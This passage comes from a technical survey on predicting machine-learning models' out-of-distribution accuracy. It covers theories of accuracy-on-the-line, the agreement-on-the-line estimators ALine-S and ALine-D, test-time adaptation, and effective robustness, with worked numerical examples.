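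Dominance limits underspecification but does not rule it out. Suppose two models have equal ID accuracy, and each is right on 5% of all images while the other is wrong. Under the ImageNet-V2 values, one of these shares could grow to about 8.5% and the other shrink to about 2.5%, so the models could end up six points apart in OOD accuracy. This would appear as a small but visible vertical gap on the scatter plot. Mania and Sra leave open whether models make such similar mistakes because of the training data, the type of model or something else.

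### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues make no assumption about which images the models get right. They specify the data and derive the line from geometry. The task has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and an input x is a list of d numbers. In the ID data, x is normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, where μ is a vector of d numbers, and every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

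μ′ = αμ + βΔ

σ′ = γσ

Here α, β and γ are positive numbers (α and γ had other meanings in the correlation property). α rescales the original difference between the classes, γ rescales the noise, and β sets the size of a new component in the direction Δ, a random vector of length 1 with all directions equally likely. The classifiers are linear, so one with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θ·x.

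The theorem holds for any θ that is independent of Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of Δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β / (γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The left side is the classifier's vertical distance, on the probit scale, from a line with slope α/γ. The right side shrinks as d grows, so in high dimension classifiers lie close to the line.

The proof needs only the formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier on this data:

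Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives the accuracy after the shift:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) × θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) + (β / (γσ)) × θ·Δ / ‖θ‖

The first term gives the straight line. In the second, θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the new direction. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this cosine is almost always close to zero.

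Miller and colleagues simulated the setting with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ = 10^−1.5, or about 0.032. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), β/(γσ) is 15.8 and the square root is 0.0086, so the deviation is at most about 0.14 probit units. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy should have 72% accuracy after the shift, and the bound allows about 67% to 77%. A typical deviation is around 0.05 units, which is less than two percentage points for this classifier. The bound has to rise to 0.23 units to cover 1,000 classifiers at once with the same confidence.

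In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line, as did nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem does not cover. But the theorem does not closely match the image experiments. Its line has no offset, so a classifier with 50% accuracy before the shift also has 50% after it, whereas the probit line for the CIFAR-10.1 scores has an offset of −0.45. The theorem also relies on a very large d. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, and if d were 3,072 and the other values were unchanged, the bound would be 0.77 units, too wide to guarantee a visible line.

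The key assumption is that the shift's direction is independent of the trained classifier. This holds for any classifier trained only on ID data, because Δ is drawn at random and the ID data contain no information about it.

Unlike the skill model, this setting allows a lot of underspecification. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy must have the same value of θ·μ / ‖θ‖, but their weights can differ freely in every direction perpendicular to μ. The shift does not expose these differences because Δ is unlikely to point along any of them. By contrast, in the first section's linear example with x₁ and x₂, the shift changed exactly the feature on which the equally accurate models disagreed. The line is therefore as much evidence about the shift as about the models, because a shift unrelated to what the classifiers have learned does not reveal their differences.

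### Three changes that break the theorem

If an adversary picks Δ after seeing the classifier and points it against the weights, the cosine is no longer close to zero. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a Δ of length only 0.03 aimed at one logistic or ridge classifier, and the trend broke down, most of all for that classifier. With the values above, the targeted classifier moves 0.47 probit units below the line, so if its ID accuracy is 80%, its OOD accuracy is about 55% instead of 72%. Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to fool a particular model, have the same effect on real networks. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist such changes can have 91% accuracy on unmodified images and about 65% under attack, while ordinary networks, which may be just as accurate on unmodified images, get 0–10% under attack.

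Outside training data can also break independence, because it may contain information about Δ. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution whose mean included the shift's new component. The classifiers did better OOD and worse ID, and each amount of extra data produced its own rough line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is why pretrained models follow a separate line on iWildCam but not on the satellite images of FMoW. They suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help with a new camera trap, whereas satellites always look straight down.

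The third change is to the shape of the noise. The theorem requires equal noise in every direction. If the ID noise instead has a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together, a classifier's probit accuracy is θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ). Adding equal noise to every coordinate, as random pixel noise does, then lowers some classifiers' accuracy much more than others'.

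In their simulation of this case, d is 500. Ten coordinates have a variance of 1/200, the other 490 have a variance of 1/2, and the shift adds 1/8 to all of them. For a classifier that relies on the ten low-variance coordinates, the noise variance becomes 26 times larger, so its probit accuracy shrinks by a factor of 5.1. For one that relies on the high-variance coordinates, the noise variance grows by only a quarter, and probit accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1.12. If both start at 90%, they end at about 60% and 87%. Equal ID accuracy therefore does not determine OOD accuracy here, even though the shift was not designed to hurt a particular model. The classifiers that did well OOD in the simulation were those with a stronger penalty on the squared size of their weights. If the shift instead multiplies Σ by a constant, every probit accuracy shrinks by the same factor and the relation is a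 straight line again.

Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on real images. With independent pixel noise, R² on CIFAR-10 was 0.44. They then replaced this noise with noise of similar magnitude that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, as they do in photographs. For the same models, R² rose to 0.93.

This is the best evidence that any of these theories describes something real, since the theory predicted which of two similar shifts would give the better line. It is still a single test on one data set, and the R² of 0.93 is below the 0.99 or so of the best natural shifts. Covariance also cannot be the full explanation, because many corruptions give a clearer line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues do not know why.

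### A line from the number of features

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) prove that the relation is exactly linear for a simplified neural network called a random-feature model. The model passes its inputs through a layer of fixed random weights, and training fits only the final layer. It predicts a number that depends linearly on the input, with some noise added to the training labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance but not how the label depends on the input.

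The line appears when the model has more random features than training examples and training uses no penalty on the weights. Write n for the number of training examples and N for the number of features. In the limit where n, N and the input dimension all grow large together, the expected squared error is

error = A + B × n / (N − n)

with one pair of constants A and B for the ID data and another for the OOD data. Adding features changes both errors only through n / (N − n), so as N varies, one error is an exact linear function of the other. With fewer features than examples, N enters the errors in more than one way, and the relation becomes highly nonlinear. A small penalty on the weights disturbs the line only slightly.

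Tripuraneni and colleagues also bound the slope. They call a shift hard if the new inputs vary relatively more in directions where the training inputs varied little. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. They point out that ImageNet models follow the same pattern, with a slope above 1 on a corrupted test set and below 1 on the version of the new test set with the highest worker agreement. This is weaker support than it looks, because both axes end at 100%, so a raw accuracy line below the diagonal tends to be steep and one above it tends to be shallow, whatever the cause.

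The theorem covers much less than the experiments. The models on its line differ only in their number of features, whereas Miller and colleagues tested models that differ in nearly everything. Ridge regression on CIFAR-10 pixels lies on the same line as the deep networks, even though its 3,072 weights per class and 50,000 training images put it far from the theorem's regime. The theorem also concerns expected error, averaged over random features, training sets and label noise, so it doesn't show whether two runs of one pipeline differ. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis of random-feature models to the line for disagreement between models.

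### Whether theory can predict a line

More recent theory has concentrated on when the line fails. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, divide the inputs of a linear classifier into signal coordinates, which determine the label, and nuisance coordinates, which are irrelevant to it. The shift moves only the nuisance coordinates. They consider a classifier that gives weight to k of these, where the smallest such weight has size τ and the largest has size M, and the shift pushes on average against the weights with strength g. For inputs that the classifier labels as positive, the probability that the shift flips the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

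Γ = k (τg − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

where C is the classifier's largest score on any such input and σ is now the spread of the shift in each coordinate. The bound requires C to be no more than τgk. With τ = M = σ = 1, g = 0.2 and C = 10, the shift flips at least 39% of these answers if k is 100, and at least 99.8% if k is 400.

This result differs from the theorem of Miller and colleagues because of the quantity g. A shift in a random direction raises the classifier's output through some weights and lowers it through others, and these effects nearly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slightly misaligned real shift can reduce OOD accuracy when a classifier uses many nuisance coordinates, and that classifiers come to use many of them by memorizing wrong labels. Under these conditions, ID and OOD accuracy can move in opposite directions.

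Developers cannot yet use any of these theories to predict which real shifts will give a line. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theorem and the skill model. Mania and Sra's conditions are measurable, but measuring closeness requires labelled data from after the shift, which a developer could use to plot the accuracies directly. In the setting of Tripuraneni and colleagues, every change of covariance gives a line once the model is large enough, so their theorem does not help identify shifts that don't give one. Sanyal and colleagues' bound identifies some harmful shifts, but only if the developer already knows how the shift is aligned with the weights.

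Comparing covariances comes closest to a usable way to predict whether the line will hold, because it needs only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. If the two covariances differ by more than a constant factor, a developer has some reason to distrust the line. It is less safe to trust the line because the covariances match, since two data sets can have the same covariance and still differ in how inputs relate to labels, as in the tabular shifts from one state to another.

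## Agreement between models and what it predicts

A developer needs labelled data from the new distribution to find the accuracy line for a shift, but with that data they could measure their model's accuracy directly. Unlabelled inputs are usually much cheaper. For example, a hospital considering a tumour classifier has plenty of its own tissue images but would have to pay pathologists to label them. For some shifts, developers can use agreement between models to estimate the line from unlabelled inputs alone.

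### What agreement measures

The agreement of two models f and g is the probability that they give the same answer:

agr(f, g) = P(f(x) = g(x))

Agreement between two models f and g is the fraction of inputs on which they give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Measuring it does not require correct labels, so a developer can run both models on unlabelled inputs and count the matches. Agreement equals the accuracy f would have if g's answers were the correct labels.

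Accuracy alone does not determine agreement. Two copies of the same model agree on every input, however inaccurate they are. Now suppose two ten-class models are each right on 90% of inputs, make mistakes independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes. They are both right on 81% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on 0.1%, so they agree on 81.1%. Real networks fall between these cases. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports an earlier finding that if two networks differ only in their random choices during training, their agreement on in-distribution test data is about equal to their accuracy. Two such networks with 90% accuracy would agree on about 90% of inputs.

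### The agreement line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested at least 150 neural networks on most shifts, largely from Miller and colleagues' collection, and 50 on ImageNet-V2. They plotted each pair of networks' OOD agreement against its ID agreement, with both axes on the probit scale. Where the accuracies of single networks fell on a line, the agreements of pairs did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset.

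| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset | R² | Agreement: slope, offset | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
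| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. The practical value of the result depends on the two lines holding or failing together. A developer can see without labels whether the agreements scatter, and if they do, the accuracies probably scatter too.

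To test whether the slopes match, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models per shift and computed the difference between the accuracy and agreement slopes in each. The 95% interval of these differences included zero for every shift with a strong line except CIFAR-10.2. The intervals are wide because each subset has only ten models, so this test could miss small differences. Comparing the OOD accuracies that the two lines predict is a more direct check. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the accuracy line for CIFAR-10.1 gives 80.6% and the agreement line gives 81.4%. For CIFAR-10.2, they give 75.7% and 80.2%, a gap of 4.5 points, although both lines fit almost perfectly.

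Even where accuracy follows a line, agreement need not follow the same one. Under the illustrative shift from earlier, with slope 0.9 and offset −0.5, the two ten-class models with independent mistakes each fall from 90% to 74.3% accuracy. If their mistakes remain independent, their agreement falls from 81.1% to 55.9%, below the 61.6% that the line predicts. Near-copies can land above the line. If two models agree on 99% of inputs both before and after the shift, the line predicts only about 94% agreement afterwards. Networks on the agreement line therefore share their mistakes to a particular degree, and Baek and colleagues do not know why.

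The pattern also holds for pairs of networks with different architectures and for pairs of checkpoints from a single training run, so it is broader than the earlier finding about seeds. It does not hold for all models. Under the fog corruption, linear models, nearest neighbours, random forests and other classical methods lie on the same accuracy line as the neural networks. But when Baek and colleagues paired models within each family, only the neural networks' agreement line matched the accuracy line. The other families' agreements often formed a line too, but with a different slope and offset.

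### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turn the match into two ways of estimating OOD accuracy. Both need several models, labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data.

ALine-S, the simpler method, fits a line to the agreements of all pairs of models on the probit scale and uses it as if it were the accuracy line. If the fit gives the illustrative line, ALine-S estimates about 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, as in the earlier worked example.

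ALine-S gives any two models with the same ID accuracy the same estimate. ALine-D also uses how often each model agrees with the others after the shift. Write z(f) for the unknown Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) of model f, and a and b for the slope and offset. If f and g both lie on the accuracy line, then the average of z(f) and z(g) equals a times the average of their probit ID accuracies, plus b. If their agreement lies on the same line, then b also equals Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) − a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement). Substituting this for b gives one equation per pair:

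½ z(f) + ½ z(g) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × [½ Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of f) + ½ Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of g) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)]

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. A set of n models gives n(n − 1)/2 equations in n unknowns, which ALine-D solves by least squares. ALine-D needs at least three models, because two models give only one equation in two unknowns.

Suppose we have used many pairs of models to estimate the agreement line's slope as 0.9 and its offset as −0.5. Models A, B and C have in-distribution accuracies of 76%, 80% and 90%. Suppose also that, after the shift, A and B agree about as often as the line predicts, but C agrees with each of them less often than predicted.

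| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement on the line | Measured OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 72% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| A and C | 78% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| B and C | 82% | 62.7% | 59.6% |

For A and C, the right side of the equation is 0.116 + 0.9 × (0.994 − 0.772) = 0.315, so z(A) + z(C) = 0.630. In the same way, z(A) + z(B) = 0.394 and z(B) + z(C) = 0.749. Solving the three equations gives z(A) = 0.138, z(B) = 0.257 and z(C) = 0.493.

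| Model | ID accuracy | ALine-S estimate | ALine-D estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| B | 80% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| C | 90% | 74.3% | 68.9% |

Both of C's pairs fall about 0.08 below the agreement line on the probit scale, and ALine-D lowers C's estimate by 0.16 because it in effect assumes that a pair's average accuracy misses the line by as much as its agreement does. This makes sense if C disagrees with the others because it makes unusual mistakes. But C would also disagree with them if it were right on many inputs that they get wrong, and ALine-D would then lower the estimate of the model that handles the shift best.

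### Errors on real shifts

Baek and colleagues compared both estimators with four simpler ones that also need no OOD labels. Three rely on a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answers. Average confidence (AC) estimates OOD accuracy as the mean confidence on OOD inputs. DOC-Feat starts with ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence from ID to OOD inputs. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of ID inputs with a confidence score above it equals ID accuracy, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above it. The fourth estimates the average OOD accuracy of two models as their OOD agreement.

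The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, rounded to one decimal place. RxRx1 is a WILDS data set of cell images from different laboratory batches.

| Shift | Agreement alone | AC | DOC-Feat | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6.7 | 66.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
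| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 2.6 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| FMoW | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| RxRx1 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | 7.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

On the eight shifts with a clear line, ALine-D's estimates are off by about two points or less, except on CIFAR-10.2, where the accuracy and agreement lines differ. Its advantage over ATC is usually small, and ATC does better on ImageNet-V2. However, ATC does poorly on models with low OOD accuracy, while ALine-D is about as accurate on weak models as on strong ones.

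Errors are larger on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where no clear line exists. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D outperforms the earlier methods even there, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam. In these cases, the developer can see beforehand that the agreements scatter, which is a warning that ALine-D's estimates may be less accurate.

A developer who has only one model can use checkpoints from its training run as the set of models to compare. Baek and colleagues did this with one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, and ALine-D estimated OOD accuracy with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

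### Fine-tuned foundation models

Most of these networks trained for a long time on the task's own data. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly. Two models fine-tuned from the same foundation model share nearly all their weights, so they may keep making the same mistakes after a shift. Their agreement would then fall less than their accuracy.

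Mehra, Saxena and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in a workshop paper, which they expanded into *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). They fine-tuned one foundation model many times and varied one source of randomness in each experiment. The sources were the starting weights of the linear head (the new final layer that turns the network's features into an answer), the order of the training data, and the choice of a random 10% of the data to train on.

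The accuracy and agreement lines reliably matched only when the models differed in their random heads. When the models differed in data order or data subset, their agreements still formed a line, but it lay too close to the diagonal, and ALine-D was less accurate. The table gives ALine-D's mean error as a percentage of the true value, so an error of 10% on a model with 50% accuracy means the estimate is off by five percentage points.

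| Fine-tuned model and shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image features, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 14.64 | 37.01 | 35.85 |
| Language model, Wikipedia questions to Amazon reviews | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| Language model, Wikipedia questions to Reddit posts | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| Language model, sentence-pair task MNLI to SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |

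In the first row, the researchers froze CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. In the other rows, they updated all the weights of a small language model. The source of randomness mattered less there, and not at all for a ResNet trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data. The source of randomness matters less the more the models' weights can diverge.

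The first row also qualifies the claim that only neural networks have matching lines, since linear classifiers on CLIP features have them too. Baek and colleagues had found no match for linear models on raw pixels. Whether a neural network supplies the features seems to matter more than whether the part trained on the task is itself a neural network.

Mehra and colleagues then pooled models fine-tuned from different language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Accuracy and agreement again fell on matching lines for both question answering and text classification. On the Reddit questions, ALine-D's error was 3.61%, compared with 19.06% for ATC. ALine-D did not always beat ATC on image models. On ImageNet-V2, its error was 8.44%, while ATC's was 3.02%.

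These comparisons leave out every shift on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. On the omitted shifts, ALine-D could fail badly, and ATC mostly did better. For classifiers on CLIP features, ALine-D's error on blurred CIFAR-100 images was 66% even with an R² of 0.93 for the agreement line, compared with 25% for ATC. Developers who use the agreement line as a check therefore need a strict R² threshold. The check is also useful only after fine-tuning, because agreement did not reliably predict the performance of pretrained language-model checkpoints without task training.

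### Adapting models to the new inputs

Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled OOD inputs while it is in use. The simplest version works on batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance. It replaces the mean and variance stored during training with those of the new data. The TENT method also adjusts the normalization layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

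Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, applied seven test-time adaptation methods to dozens of architectures. These methods are meant to raise OOD accuracy, but they also made it more predictable. Before adaptation, models with 92–95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from 10% to 50% on shifts such as Gaussian noise. After adaptation with TENT, the R² between ID and OOD values on Gaussian noise was close to 1 for both accuracy and agreement. On Camelyon17, it rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. With the best adaptation method, ALine-D's error in estimating OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 13.46 points to 1.42.

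Kim and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Miller and colleagues, in which a shift that only rescales the class means and the noise gives a perfect line. They compared the features that a network passes to its final layer for CIFAR-10 images and for the noisy images, and found that adaptation with TENT brought the shift close to this form. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values differ only in scale, rose from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. From the change in scale, the theorem predicts a slope of about 0.75 for the accuracy line, and the fitted slope was 0.78.

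This is good evidence that the geometry matters. The tight line can't be an artefact of models recovering their ID accuracy, because on ImageNet images with shot noise it held even though a gap of about 40 points between ID and OOD accuracy remained after adaptation. T3A, which adapts only the final classifier and not the features, gave much weaker lines.

Adaptation does not always improve the estimates. Across the ImageNet-C corruptions, ALine-D's error was 5.95 points without adaptation, 6.09 with new normalization statistics and 4.57 with TENT. For unadapted models, ATC was more accurate than either ALine method on this data set.

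### Theory of the agreement line

Lee and colleagues derive a disagreement line for random-feature models. These models predict a number, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. In the regime where Tripuraneni and colleagues found an exact line for error, disagreement also follows an exact line as the number of features varies. This holds for two models with separate random weights, whether or not they share a training set, but not for two models that share their random weights and differ only in training data.

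The slope of the disagreement line equals that of the error line, but the offsets can differ. If they do, a version of ALine-S for this setting would have the right slope but be off by the same constant for every model. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, the offsets were close for most shifts, and the theory does not explain why.

Lee and colleagues trained random-feature models on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17 and measured error and disagreement after a distribution shift. Disagreement followed a line on all three data sets, but error showed no clear linear trend, especially on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. They attribute the missing trend in error to a change in how labels depend on inputs, which affects error but not disagreement. These models differ from the neural networks for which Baek and colleagues report a match, but a developer who relied on the agreement check here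 would have been falsely reassured.

The problem affects any estimator that uses no OOD labels. Suppose a shift in a two-class task swaps the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. Every pair of models agrees as often as before, so the agreement line is the diagonal. But a model with accuracy p before the shift has accuracy 1 − p after it, so the accuracy line has a slope of −1. Both lines are perfectly straight, yet ALine-S would estimate 90% OOD accuracy for a model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 10%. Real shifts are rarely this extreme, but the tabular shifts between US states also change the label for a given input, so a tight agreement line there gives little assurance that the estimate is accurate.

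*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) shows that agreement-on-the-line can arise in linear classifiers when each class follows a Gaussian distribution. It approximates a classifier trained by gradient descent from a random start as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random vector. Two such classifiers share the learned part but have different random parts, which fits the finding that fine-tuned models need different random heads to show agreement-on-the-line.

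They also prove that the scatter of the agreements around their line is at least proportional to the scatter of the accuracies around theirs. In this setting, a tight agreement line therefore guarantees a tight accuracy line, which is the inference developers want to make. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the researchers report that experiments on CIFAR-10-C support the result.

### Disagreement and underspecification

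The agreement line provides evidence for both sides of the debate. Disagreement between networks grows under shift by a predictable amount, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour after a shift is arbitrary. Although the amount is predictable, the networks still disagree. On the illustrative line, two models with 80% ID accuracy and 78% ID agreement both have 60.2% OOD accuracy, and their OOD agreement is 57.7%. They therefore disagree on 22% of inputs before the shift and about 42% after it.

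How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. In a two-class task, one of two disagreeing models must be right, so each of these models would be right on about 21% of inputs where the other is wrong. With many classes, most disagreements could be between two wrong answers, and that share could be as low as 2.5%. Either way, a developer who picked one of the models by ID accuracy would get the expected accuracy. But that model could fail on quite different people or cases than the other, and neither line measures that difference.

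ALine-S can estimate a drop in accuracy under shift only if agreement between models drops too. If a pipeline always returned the same model, every pair would agree on every input, however much accuracy fell. The models must therefore disagree more under shift, which is underspecification at the level of individual inputs.

Structural conflict produces the opposite error. If the best ID predictor relies on a spurious feature, all the models learn to use it and give the same wrong answers when it stops following the label. Suppose such models have 80% ID accuracy and agree on 95% of inputs both before and after a shift that cuts their accuracy to 60%. Their agreements lie on the diagonal, so ALine-S estimates that they still have 80% accuracy. The fine-tuned models that differed only in data order failed in a similar way, because their agreement fell too little. Different heads fixed that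 failure because it came from the models' common starting weights, but new seeds won't help when the training data themselves favour the spurious feature.

Researchers have also deliberately made agreement stop matching accuracy. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes an experiment that regrouped images by how blue they were, which changed the balance between common and rare features. According to the theory behind the experiment, agreement should stop matching accuracy when this balance changes. Without labels, high agreement under shift therefore doesn't show whether models are accurate, since models that have all kept the right features agree as often as models that have all kept the same wrong one.

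## What effective robustness measures

ALine-S gives every model the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for it, so it can't detect a model that handles a shift better than the line predicts. Such models exist, and researchers measure how far they lie above the line, which is their effective robustness, to tell whether a training method has made a model more robust or only more accurate.

### Effective and relative robustness

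Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use two measures. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Effective robustness (ρ) is the vertical distance, in percentage points, from a model's dot to the line on the scatter plot. Taori and colleagues fit the line on the logit scale using only models trained without special robustness methods, so ordinary models have a ρ near zero.

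Relative robustness is the plain gain in OOD accuracy. If a method changes model f into model f′, it is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The table applies both measures to the illustrative line with slope 0.9 and offset −0.5.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 0 | – |
| Same model with more ID training data | 80% | 60.0% | 60.2% | −0.2 | 4.6 |
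| Same model with a successful robustness method | 76% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The extra data raise the model's accuracy after the shift by 4.6 points, but the line predicts a gain of 4.8 points from the rise in ID accuracy, so the model has almost no effective robustness. The robustness method leaves ID accuracy unchanged, so its whole gain after the shift counts as effective robustness.

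In general, relative robustness is the gain that the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy, plus the change in effective robustness:

τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

A method can raise effective robustness and still lower OOD accuracy if it lowers ID accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if it raises both effective robustness and OOD accuracy.

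Models higher on the illustrative line have a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, even though every model on the line has zero effective robustness. The gap therefore can't serve as a simpler measure of effective robustness.

### Which methods rise above the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They describe 78 standard models, 86 models that use a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 models trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. These counts add up to 194, not 204. The robustness methods include adversarial training and special forms of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

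Seven of the shifts are natural, meaning nobody modified the images. Four replace the ImageNet test set with other photographs or video frames of the same kinds of object. Two compare a video frame with the worst-classified of its neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. The last is ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The synthetic conditions include 38 types of image corruption, images redrawn in another style, and adversarial examples.

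On the four shifts to new photographs or frames, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well. R² was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two video data sets. Robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts, except for a few methods on the video data set with an R² of 0.83.

Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on more data. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, which used Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had 1.1 points, which reduced its accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had −0.23 points, so more data doesn't guarantee higher effective robustness.

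Adversarial training gave a misleading result on two data sets of neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one and 4.9 on the other, but for ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Although the models had become less sensitive to small changes between frames, they were still less accurate after the shift than the ordinary models they were meant to improve on.

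Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Many models had substantial effective robustness to image corruptions, but its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Models trained on extra data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, though the gains varied. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points, along with 5.7 points of relative robustness. A method can therefore lift a model far above the line for one shift and leave it on the line for another, so a claim that a model is robust should name the shift.

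### Models trained on other data

CLIP was further above the line on several natural shifts than earlier models were. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web with their paired text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's labelled data.

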